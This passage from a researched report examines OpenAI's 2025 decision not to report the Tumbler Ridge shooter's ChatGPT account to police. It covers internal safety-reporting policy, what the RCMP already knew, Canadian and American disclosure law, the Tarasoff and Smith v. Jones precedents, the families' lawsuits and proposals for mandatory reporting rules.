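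The January policy covers misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. One of its examples is insufficient mitigation of known misuse. An employee could reasonably argue that banning a dangerous user without telling anyone fits that description, although the other examples are mostly about how models behave and how OpenAI launches them.

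OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions with colleagues. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance then consults experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or take it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

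The route to the board committee could matter in a case like this, because the dissenters disagreed with the company's leaders. But Compliance decides whether a concern goes that far. Its stated goal is to check whether the right decision-makers had enough information, and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI also asks staff in the policy to consider whether a decision they dislike was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". About a dozen people had debated Van Rootselaar's account, so Compliance could have found that the process had worked and left the decision unchanged.

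There is no deadline for reviewing a safety concern. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Even two business days would be too slow for an attack planned for the next morning. Speed mattered less in this case, because almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. The January policy was in place for the last four weeks of that time, and a dissenter could have used it then to ask for another review of the account.

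OpenAI also tells staff they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including law enforcement, without notifying the company. This may not protect an employee who sent a user's name and conversations to the RCMP. The section is mainly about reporting concerns to regulators and other authorities, and most of its examples are American. The same policy lists mishandling user data and disclosing confidential information without authorization as misconduct. An employee would probably want legal advice before contacting the police.

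Leaking to the press is also on the list of misconduct, with limited exceptions in the European Union. If the people who told the Journal about the debate were OpenAI employees at the time, they risked discipline. Without them, the public might never have learned that anyone had wanted to call the police.

In October 2026, three employees whom OpenAI had fired said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The dispute wasn't about Van Rootselaar and came too late to have influenced anyone in June 2025, but it could make people who know about the debate more reluctant to talk about it now.

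### The records that would settle it

The most useful document would be the case file for the June 2025 account. It should show who reviewed the conversations, what they recommended, and who closed the case and when. If the Intelligence and Investigations team wrote down its recommendation, that record would also show whether the team thought the danger was imminent as well as credible.

To test the allegation about Lehane, the lawyers need the written referral procedure and organization chart that OpenAI had in June 2025. The procedure would show whose approval a referral required, and the chart would show whether Kwon's description of the reporting lines was accurate then. Neither would prove that people followed the procedure, so the lawyers would also need the emails and chat messages in which staff made their case to leaders and received an answer. Those messages are the best place to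 look for Altman's part in the decision, if he had one, and for any mention of publicity, precedent or a listing.

Notes from the summer meeting would establish its date and show whether Van Rootselaar's account was among the roughly ten cases. Sworn testimony from Kwon, Lehane, Altman and the investigators could fill gaps in the documents, particularly if the leaders gave their answer in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

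Some of this may stay secret even if the lawsuits go ahead. American law generally protects confidential communications made to seek legal advice. OpenAI's lawyers appear to have been closely involved in decisions about referrals, so the company could try to withhold their messages. The plaintiffs could answer that whether to call the police was a business decision, and that messages about it are not privileged just because a lawyer took part.

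OpenAI also wants the cases moved to Canada. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the police, mental-health providers and much of the evidence about what caused the attack are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas. That is a reasonable point about the attack, but evidence about who made the June decision is more likely to be with OpenAI and its staff in San Francisco.

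## Whether a police report could have prevented the attack

In February 2026, David Eby said it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the attack. That depends largely on what the RCMP would have done with a report from OpenAI, and they already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

### What the police already knew

The day after the shooting, Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said officers had gone to Van Rootselaar's family home many times over several years because of concerns about her mental health. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), they had apprehended her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and she sometimes ended up in hospital. The Globe and Mail reported that she spent weeks in treatment in Prince George in 2023. The last reported police visit, in spring 2025,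 concerned her mental health, including self-harm, and came at most a few months before OpenAI banned her account.

Police also knew there had been guns in the house, because officers had seized firearms there under the Criminal Code a couple of years before the attack. They returned the guns after the owner petitioned a court. Van Rootselaar had once held a firearms licence herself, which McDonald believed had expired in 2024.

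Police described Van Rootselaar as "obsessed with guns" in an application for a warrant to search the home, dated the day after the attack, and as "fascinated by firearms" in a document dated nine days later, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). Local officers may have known about her interest in guns from earlier visits, but the documents don't show that anyone in the RCMP saw her that way in June 2025.

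A referral would have added evidence that she was thinking about shooting other people. The publicly described police visits were about her mental health, and nothing published shows whether officers ever asked her about harming anyone else. But the RCMP already knew that guns in that house could be dangerous, because they had seized some before.

### The guns that police seized and gave back

If the police still had the guns in June 2025, a referral could have given them new grounds for keeping them. McDonald said only that the guns were returned "at a later point in time". A relative told The Globe and Mail that they were returned roughly a month before the shooting, which would mean January 2026. A Global News video caption of 12 February also described the guns as "recently returned", citing police, but the RCMP have not published a date.

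A photograph complicates the relative's account. In August 2024 Van Rootselaar's mother posted a Facebook photo of about half a dozen long guns in a cabinet, the Saskatchewan radio station CJME reported. CFJC Today's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter’s mother were legal* noted that it was unclear whether these were among the guns police seized. Police may have seized the guns after the photo was taken or returned them much earlier than the relative remembered, or the family may have had other guns that police never took. FBI documents indicate that Van Rootselaar sent photos of guns to an American acquaintance in 2025, so she may have had access to some that year, though she could have taken the pictures earlier.

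The reason for the return is also unclear. Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, told Global News that people very rarely get seized guns back, particularly in cases involving young people. Dan Jones, a retired Edmonton police officer, said an owner might get them back by showing that the person of concern was properly medicated and had gone a couple of years without incident, or had moved out. If a court approved the return in January 2026, it did so less than a year after police had visited over self-harm. Lawyers who spoke to CTV News asked why guns went back to a home where officers had apprehended a teenager under the Mental Health Act.

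Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer who specialized in firearms enforcement, suggested another explanation in CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026). He argued that poor handling of seizures and court deadlines could have led police to return guns they should have kept. Nobody has shown that this happened in Van Rootselaar's case. If it did, reporting the ChatGPT conversations might have made no difference, because police would have had to return the guns on procedural grounds before a judge considered the danger.

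The evidence conflicts on whether she used any of the returned guns in the attack. On 13 February, McDonald said that police had never seized the gun believed to have been used at the home or the "main firearm" used at the school, and that the origin of the school weapon was "currently unknown". In October, The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) described an FBI complaint that includes chats in which Van Rootselaar allegedly planned to use a rifle that police had confiscated and returned. In November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported a claim in a court filing that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the attack.

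McDonald may have been wrong, since he was speaking three days after the attack and police were still trying to trace several guns in March. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns* put the number at four. Both accounts may also be partly right. Police recovered two guns at the school, and McDonald ruled out an earlier seizure only for the main one, so the other could have been the returned rifle. Van Rootselaar could also have changed her plans after the chats.

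The RCMP could say whether she used a returned gun but have chosen not to. In September, Bronskill (2026) reported in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* that Commissioner Mike Duheme had written in a letter that details of the firearms would stay confidential during the investigation. The following month, the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, called disclosing them "irresponsible". The later evidence makes it more plausible that she used a returned gun than McDonald's statement suggested, but neither a court filing nor a chat about an intended weapon proves it.

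### What officers could lawfully have done

The least intrusive police response would have been a welfare check. Officers can knock on a door and ask to speak to someone without a warrant, but the family can refuse to let them in. To enter without consent, officers need reason to believe that someone's life or safety is in danger. In *R. v. Godoy* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a forced entry after a disconnected emergency call, but only to find and help the person, not to search the house. Scenarios that someone had typed days earlier would probably not have justified forcing the door.

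Section 28 of British Columbia's Mental Health Act allows officers to take a person to be examined if they appear to have a mental disorder and are acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. Officers can rely on information they receive as well as on what they see, so they could have considered Van Rootselaar's conversations. But the evidence would still have had to show that she was acting dangerously, and if she had been calm and said she had been writing stories, she might not have met the test. If officers had taken her in, a doctor would have decided whether she stayed.

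Section 117.04 of the Criminal Code lets officers seize guns if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a person's possession of them endangers that person or anyone else. The obstacle in this case was ownership, because McDonald said Van Rootselaar had no firearms registered to her, while her mother had a valid licence and could own ordinary rifles and shotguns without registering them. Prohibiting the daughter from having guns would not by itself have removed her mother's, but a law passed in 2023 lets a court order someone who lives with a prohibited person to store their own guns elsewhere.

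| Measure | What it requires | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare check | Nothing to knock and ask; a danger to life or safety to enter without consent | The length of the visit |
| Examination and detention under the Mental Health Act | For officers, an apparent mental disorder and dangerous behaviour; for detention, a doctor's finding that the person needs hospital treatment and supervision | Up to 48 hours on one medical certificate; up to a month on two, with renewals |
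| Gun seizure | Reasonable grounds to believe that possession endangers someone; normally a warrant, except in urgent cases | Until a judge decides, with a hearing due within 30 days according to Global News |
| Gun prohibition | Evidence that satisfies a judge the person poses a risk | Up to 30 days in an emergency; up to five years after a hearing |
| Order to store household guns elsewhere | A prohibition order against someone living in the home | Up to 30 days in an emergency; possibly longer after a hearing |

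Officers might not have needed to prove Van Rootselaar's intentions or decide whether the ChatGPT scenarios were fantasy. Lawyers and firearms instructors told Global News that police can also seize guns if the owner stores them improperly or if an unlicensed member of the household can get into the gun safe. Police found unsecured firearms at the home after the attack, according to Q107. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns* (2026) reports that James Bryant, the American acquaintance, told officers that Van Rootselaar stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room. If storage was as poor in June 2025, officers could have found grounds to seize the guns if they had persuaded her mother to show them the safe.

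### The eight months after the ban

OpenAI's ban closed the June 2025 account but did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. In a letter, O'Leary implied that Van Rootselaar had evaded the company's system for detecting banned users who return, but did not explain why the system failed or say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. Q107 reported that OpenAI had banned both accounts without telling the RCMP at the time, which conflicts with O'Leary's statement that the company found the second account only after the attack.

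The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI never really banned Van Rootselaar and only deactivated her account reversibly. OpenAI acknowledges that users can appeal a ban, so the possibility of reversal is not damning by itself, and there is no public evidence that the company restored the June 2025 account. The lawyers have a stronger claim if they mean that OpenAI closed the account without keeping her off ChatGPT. Even a fully effective ban would have left her free to use other chatbots and talk to other people.

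American prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar did talk to someone else. In October 2026 they charged Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiring with her to murder people in a foreign country. A grand jury then indicted Bryant, which means there was probable cause to pursue the case, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). Probable cause is a far lower standard than proof of guilt. Bryant, who uses female pronouns and goes by Melody, was due to enter a plea later that month, according to The Canadian Press' *Alleged Tumbler Ridge mass shooting conspirator set to enter plea* (2026). Everything that follows about the two of them is an allegation.

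Van Rootselaar and Bryant met on a random chat site and kept in touch on Discord. KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026) reported that they were in frequent contact in the six months before the attack. *'I shot them'* (Holliday, 2026) reported that in August 2025 Van Rootselaar wrote that she wanted to commit the deadliest mass shooting in Canadian history and would prefer to attack a mall. According to the complaint, the two discussed preparation and coordination between November 2025 and 10 February 2026. In January 2026, she asked whether Bryant would report her if she chose her old school instead of a mall.

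The earliest reported talk of a mass shooting came about two months after the ban, and the documented planning with Bryant began about five months after it. Officers who visited in June might have found no plan because she had not yet made one. They would have had little basis for arresting her or warning the school, since months later she apparently still imagined the attack happening somewhere else. However, prosecutors chose the messages that support a conspiracy charge, and she and Bryant had reportedly known each other since 2023, so earlier messages could show that she was planning something before August.

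Prosecutors also allege that the day before the attack, she told Bryant she did not want to go through with it unless she knew someone would livestream it. Bryant had reportedly tried to talk her out of it at some point. If these allegations are true, she was still wavering the day before, which makes it more plausible that someone could have changed her mind months earlier.

The Discord messages were much more explicit than anything known to have been in the June 2025 ChatGPT account. Holliday reported that Discord passed the conversation to the authorities shortly after the attack. The RCMP (2026) said it contacted the US Department of Homeland Security within days, after receiving information from one of the online platforms Van Rootselaar used. A report to police in December or January based on the Discord messages would have had a far better chance of stopping the attack than one in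 June based on the ChatGPT scenarios.

### What a successful referral would have needed

A June referral could have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had sent it, the right officers had received it and acted on it, and the effects of their actions had lasted until February.

OpenAI could have met the first condition by itself. The company apparently had no ready contact at the RCMP, which would have made a report harder to deliver, but in June a delay of a few days or even weeks would not have mattered.

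A greater risk was that nobody would connect the report with the existing police file. Van Rootselaar went by several surnames. CFJC Today reported that officers received different names for her on the day of the attack and at first thought there might be two shooters. But Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 people, and local officers had been to the house repeatedly. If OpenAI's records included her name or location, the report would probably have reached someone who knew the family.

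Officers would probably also have acted on a report, since they had visited the household before, taken Van Rootselaar for assessment and seized guns. It is harder to judge how much they would have done. They could have treated the report as another mental-health call, spoken to her mother and left. The conversations would have given them a reason to ask about guns, but the owner of the seized guns had gone to court to get them back, so officers could not have counted on the household to give up others willingly.

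The last condition was the hardest to meet. A welfare check might have frightened her or prompted her mother to lock the guns away, but its effects could easily have worn off by the autumn. A 48-hour or one-month hospital stay would probably have ended long before February. Earlier stays had not resolved her problems, and according to the FBI complaint she became angrier and more suicidal after being institutionalized. Another forced stay could have treated her effectively or deepened her grievance.

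A long-term gun prohibition, by contrast, could still have been in force in February even if her state of mind had not changed. It would have required a companion order to keep her mother's guns elsewhere, and a judge willing to extend both orders well beyond the 30 days allowed in an emergency. If she took the guns she used from the family safe, as Bryant reportedly told officers, she would have had to find others as an unlicensed 18-year-old in a remote town. But if the main weapon came from elsewhere, as McDonald's statement left open, an order covering the family's guns might not have stopped her.

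The strongest argument that a report could have prevented the attack is that it might have kept the guns away from her. That would not have required police to uncover a plot in June 2025 or a doctor to cure her. If the relative was right that the guns were returned in January 2026, and she used one of them, then police had the weapon while OpenAI's staff were debating whether to call them. A referral could have put her conversations before the judge who decided whether to return it. If the guns were already back in the house by June, police would have had to seize them again and keep them. Eby's claim that OpenAI could have prevented the attack is reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence does not show that a referral would have prevented it.

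## What the law required and who should set the rule

In June 2025, Canadian privacy law gave OpenAI some discretion to report the conversations to police, and American law probably did too, but no statute in either country required it to. The families' lawsuits depend partly on whether OpenAI had a duty to report them anyway under general negligence law.

### When OpenAI could lawfully tell the police

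Canada's main privacy law for businesses is the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. Canadian regulators apply it to OpenAI, as in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026), which followed a joint investigation of the company with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Section 7(3) of the Act lists when a company may disclose personal information without the person's knowledge or consent, and two of the situations it lists could have covered a referral to police.

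A company can disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence someone has committed or is about to commit. A shooting planned for the next day clearly qualifies. Several days of gun-violence scenarios with no known date meet this test less easily, unless typing them was itself an offence, which is doubtful. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, point out that some laws against threats are written on the assumption that the threat could reach another person. Courts would have to decide whether words typed only to a chatbot count as threats.

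A company can also give information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. No one needs to have broken the law, and the person in danger can be the user, so signs that Van Rootselaar might hurt herself could have qualified. But the company must then tell the user in writing without delay, so Van Rootselaar, and perhaps her mother, would have learned that someone else had her conversations. That might have prompted the family to act, or it might have led her to hide her thoughts more carefully.

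Neither exception uses the word "imminent". "About to" and "emergency" imply some urgency, but a company with good reason to fear for someone's life could arguably have relied on PIPEDA to report a case that didn't meet OpenAI's threshold. Canadian privacy law therefore doesn't explain why the threshold was so strict.

American law might have barred OpenAI from reporting the conversations. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from knowingly revealing the contents, with a list of exceptions that FindLaw reproduces. One exception lets a company disclose messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". OpenAI's June 2025 threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, is so close to this wording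 that the company may have modelled its rule on the Act.

If the Act applied, its emergency exception allowed OpenAI to disclose the messages only if staff believed an attack was close. The exception would not have covered a threat they considered credible but not urgent, and the victims' lawyers' account of the investigators' finding leaves open that they saw it that way. This is the best legal argument for the leaders' decision, although OpenAI has publicly defended the decision by citing its own threshold and users' privacy. Another exception covers disclosures the user has consented to. OpenAI could have argued that Van Rootselaar had consented, because its privacy policy tells users that it may share information with governments for public safety.

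### Foreign police and chatbots under the American act

The RCMP is probably not a "governmental entity". The Act defines the term as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government, according to the text on CustomsMobile. In 2006 Congress deleted the words "Federal, State, or local" from the emergency exception, as CounselStack's amendment history shows, but the same law added this definition, so the deletion doesn't seem to have extended the exception to foreign police. A newer exception for foreign governments covers only orders from countries that have a special agreement with the United States, so it wouldn't cover a tip that OpenAI volunteered.

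The Act restricts giving customer records, such as a name and address, to governmental entities, but lets a company give them to anyone else. Under a literal reading of the definition, OpenAI could therefore have told the RCMP who Van Rootselaar was, but not what she had typed. A report without her messages would have been much less useful, though local officers would have recognized her name.

The definition of "governmental entity" was at most an inconvenience, because OpenAI could have told the FBI, which could have passed the messages to Canada. The FBI passed on OpenAI's information in the Brazilian farmer's case.

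Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer answers. They have also treated search queries as the contents of such communications. On that reasoning, prompts to ChatGPT and its replies are contents too. Pfefferkorn also cites a Homeland Security agent's application for a warrant to OpenAI, which relied on the Act, but concedes that the agent may have copied an old template.

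Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, which is narrower than ruling that it doesn't apply. OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, and another company could win the point with a better argument. If Corley's doubts prove right, the Act did not bar a referral to anyone in June 2025. OpenAI's lawyers could not have known that then, and might reasonably have advised caution.

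### Whether any law required a report

Both statutes set out when a company *may* disclose information. PIPEDA also permits disclosures "required by law", but the requirement must come from another law. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that no clear Canadian legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities when they detect potentially dangerous behaviour. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, published the analysis in May 2026 as the author's opinion, not the clinic's position. Cheon and colleagues likewise found that American law permits but does not require emergency disclosures.

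Legislators have required companies to report other kinds of activity. American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. Canadian banks must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing. Lawmakers in both countries could have written a similar rule for threats of violence in chatbot conversations, but they had not done so by June 2025.

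Judges also develop the law of negligence case by case. They can find that a company should have acted with more care even if no statute required it to, and they apply that finding to events that have already happened. The families need a court to recognize such a duty, and the closest precedents are about therapists.

### The therapist cases

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told a therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided he needed confinement and notified the campus police. Officers found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he later killed her.

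Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The modern duty to warn comes from this ruling. California later wrote a version of the duty into statute, and therapists there can now meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 American states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 others permit therapists to disclose threats, and four do neither.

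*Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for both sides. The therapists could be held liable even though they had called the campus police, so a call may not always be enough. But the police let the man go after speaking to him, even though his therapists had reported his threat against a specific woman. OpenAI can cite that to show that the benefit of a call is uncertain.

Canada's leading case on disclosing confidential threats is *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A lawyer had sent a client accused of a violent sexual assault to a psychiatrist for help with the defence. The man described plans to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. When the psychiatrist learned that the sentencing judge might never hear this, he asked the courts for permission to disclose it. The privilege between lawyer and client, one of the strongest protections in Canadian law, covered the conversation, but a majority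 of the Supreme Court of Canada held that public safety can override the privilege. Judges should ask whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger is imminent.

*Smith v. Jones* is often treated as Canada's *Tarasoff*, but it allowed disclosure without requiring it. *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, a Future of Good op-ed by a Simon Fraser University researcher, describes the *Tarasoff* principle as "adopted across Canada", a claim this ruling weakens. Professional rules may oblige some Canadian clinicians to act, but *Smith v. Jones* doesn't by itself create a duty that the families could enforce.

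The court's idea of imminence helps them more. The majority accepted that a sufficiently clear and serious threat can create a sense of urgency without a particular date. Threats against a narrow group might be specific enough even if threats against a whole city might be too vague. If Van Rootselaar's June messages contained a serious threat against pupils at a particular school, a Canadian judge could find the group identifiable and the danger urgent even if she had set no date. The published descriptions establish only that the violence she described was serious.

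### How far OpenAI resembles a therapist

OpenAI, like a therapist, can learn of a danger that nobody else knows about. Lior adds that the usual objection to a duty to warn, that it breaks confidentiality, is weaker for AI companies because they have never owed users the confidentiality that a therapist owes a patient.

But the therapists' duty is based on a professional's judgment about a patient in their care, and OpenAI's reviewers don't treat or meet users. The op-ed in Future of Good criticizes OpenAI for making "a clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make". That criticism could support a duty to pass difficult cases to someone better equipped, or a rule that courts shouldn't hold a company to a clinician's standard.

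Scale matters too, since a therapist sees only a limited number of patients. Poddar's victim was also easy to identify, but Lior acknowledges that it may be unclear to whom a chatbot company owes the duty.

In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) proposes a narrow duty, triggered when an automated system flags a conversation and a person then reviews it. A company would not be liable for missing one dangerous conversation among billions, but it could be liable for what it did after its staff had read one. Lior therefore considers the Van Rootselaar case relatively straightforward.

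Lior's narrow duty is easy to apply to what OpenAI knew, but harder to apply to what it should have concluded. Lior writes that the warning signs were "clear", relying partly on a New York Times investigation of Van Rootselaar's social media posts about weapons, drugs and mental health. Nothing published shows that OpenAI's reviewers saw those posts. Even under this duty, a court would have to decide what a reasonable company would have done with the June 2025 conversations alone.

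A narrow duty that applies only once someone has reviewed a conversation could also backfire. A company could reduce its legal exposure by reviewing fewer conversations. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, but companies would still have the incentive, and the duty would favour companies that never review conversations over those that do, such as OpenAI.

### What the families have to prove

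Seven suits in April 2026 and thirty more on 2 September brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the second group, saying in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) that the company had walked away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful. He also said the province intended to join the litigation as long as this didn't interfere with the families' access to justice. The province sued on 21 September.

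The families rely on four main legal theories, which differ in what the lawyers must prove and in which of Van Rootselaar's two ChatGPT accounts matters most.

| Theory | What the plaintiffs must show | Account that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn police | OpenAI had a duty to protect others from this user, and a reasonable company would have called | June 2025 account |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI took on the job of protecting people from dangerous users and did it carelessly | June 2025 account |
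| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew of the planned violence and gave substantial help | Second account |
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, and a flaw in its design helped to cause the attack | Both |

The claim that OpenAI failed to warn police fits the public controversy best, but American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from a third person's crime. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as that of therapist and patient, and the families must persuade a court that OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar also qualifies. Colin Doyle, who teaches at Loyola Law School, told CBC News in a comment reproduced by LMU Newsroom that the American system generally "disfavors having a company be responsible" for other people's independent actions. Even if a court recognizes the duty, the families must also show that a call to police would probably have prevented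 the attack.

A claim of negligent undertaking doesn't require a special relationship. Someone who volunteers for a protective task can be liable for doing it badly, as a passer-by might be for starting to rescue a swimmer and then abandoning them in deeper water. OpenAI chose to scan conversations for violence and to investigate. But in most American courts, plaintiffs usually also have to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the company had taken over a duty someone else owed, or that people relied on the company to do the task. The police can't have relied on OpenAI to report an account they had never heard of. The families might do better to argue that the ban increased the danger by pushing Van Rootselaar to an account nobody was watching. They would need evidence that she was less dangerous while OpenAI could see her conversations.

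To prove aiding and abetting, the lawyers must show that OpenAI actually knew about the violence it was allegedly helping. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by hosting and recommending extremist posts. That case concerned a federal anti-terrorism statute, and ChatGPT's help could be much more direct than hosting because it writes its own answers. Knowledge is harder to prove, because if OpenAI found the second account only after the attack, no employee knew what ChatGPT was writing to her there. The lawyers would have to show that someone did know, or persuade a court that information in the company's systems counts as the company's knowledge.

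Defective design may be the families' most promising theory, because it doesn't depend on a duty to call anyone. They can argue that a safer chatbot would have refused to discuss an attack, and that a better system would have stopped a banned user from returning. They would first have to convince the court that ChatGPT is legally a product, which Lior describes as an unresolved question. They can take some encouragement from Corley's December order, in which she called ChatGPT's responses to a troubled minor "a central issue", because that issue has much more to do with design than with the decision in June 2025.

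The allegations about Altman and Lehane matter mainly for punitive damages, which California allows against a company only if someone senior took part in or approved the misconduct.

### OpenAI's attempt to move the cases to Canada

OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the suits. Its main reported argument is that they belong in British Columbia because the attack raises questions about the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes a motion in which the company argued that British Columbia's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based in California.

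American judges can dismiss a case that another country's courts are much better placed to hear, and they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American plaintiff's. So the argument is serious, at least on what caused the attack.

But three days after Weichel's report, the province weakened the argument by suing in California. A court may find it hard to accept that respect for British Columbia requires moving the cases there when its government wants them heard in California.

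When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT, the company took the opposite position and argued that the case belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected that argument in November, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the publishers suing. The two positions may be consistent, since a company can train a model in one country while a killer acts in another. The Ontario ruling may also help OpenAI in California, because it suggests that a Canadian court would accept jurisdiction over the company.

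The choice between Canadian and California law matters a great deal. The Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, while California has no general cap. Canadian courts are also cautious about making one person answer for another's acts. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the hosts of a party owed no duty of care to a woman injured by a guest who drove drunk. The court left room for exceptions, including for people who create or control an obvious risk and for businesses with responsibilities to the public. The families could argue that both exceptions apply to OpenAI.

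As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on the motions had been reported, and Corley's order on the chat logs did not decide who was liable. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reported that the plaintiffs would file amended complaints on 8 December, quoting at length from Van Rootselaar's conversations. An amended complaint normally replaces the old one, so OpenAI may have to argue for dismissal again.

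### Who should decide when a company calls the police

Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies must contact police, and considers it unacceptable for a company to decide alone. Former OpenAI investigator Tim Marple has also criticized self-regulation, though his criticism is about the practice in general rather than the June 2025 decision.

Giansante makes the fullest case for a law, arguing that companies will tend to do nothing if they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong, and that voluntary promises can't fix that. Giansante also rejects a proposal from chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George to ban children under 16 from AI tools, because a ban wouldn't settle what companies should do when they detect something alarming. The argument about incentives is convincing, but a reporting law needs a threshold, and Giansante doesn't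 propose one. Banks are also an imperfect model, because Canadian banks send their suspicions to a specialized financial intelligence agency, which decides what to pass to police. No such agency exists for chatbot conversations.

Solomon's demands left the company with more control. He wanted OpenAI to recheck a year of flagged cases to find other users the old threshold had missed, but OpenAI would do the checking using its own criteria. According to Diab, the company agreed. Its October count of referrals doesn't show whether any came from that review. Solomon and Altman also reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. This would be a bigger change because outsiders would help decide who gets reported, but it would also mean more strangers reading private conversations.

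The strongest practical argument for a common rule is that companies' rules differ so much. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI in October 2026. Only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to people's lives or physical safety, and only OpenAI stated that a human reviews each case first. Anthropic allows itself to disclose information to prevent serious harm to people or property. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman on a written-threats charge after Anthropic reported messages in which she told its chatbot, Claude, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Her messages named a target and a weapon, so OpenAI might well have reported her too. In a vaguer case, whether the police hear about a user could depend on which chatbot the user chose.

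The study also found that no company published the specific facts that decide a referral or stated whether it tells users afterwards. Even OpenAI's narrow rule is uncertain, because its later privacy policy still allows wider sharing with governments, and OpenAI does not explain which document takes priority. These findings describe published policies rather than practice, and the three evaluators, all co-authors, had to interpret loosely written text. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgments.

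Cheon and colleagues propose a rule that would always require serious harm, human review and a published list of deciding factors. Normally it would also require an imminent danger and an identifiable target, but a company could waive these two if there was concrete evidence of the user's means and preparations and a reviewer had confirmed that the user intended to attack and realistically could. The published descriptions of the June 2025 account mention no preparations, so it would probably fail this test. So a rule written by outsiders who knew about Tumbler Ridge could have left the decision unchanged.

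### Objections to mandatory reporting

In the op-ed that defended judging OpenAI by its processes, Geist proposed first requiring companies to publish their standards for escalating a case beyond a flag or a ban, along with annual totals of their disclosures to police. If those standards looked too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. He opposes lowering the threshold but is open to government standards. His plan would not have helped Tumbler Ridge in June 2025, but it would have let Canadians object to the threshold before anyone died.

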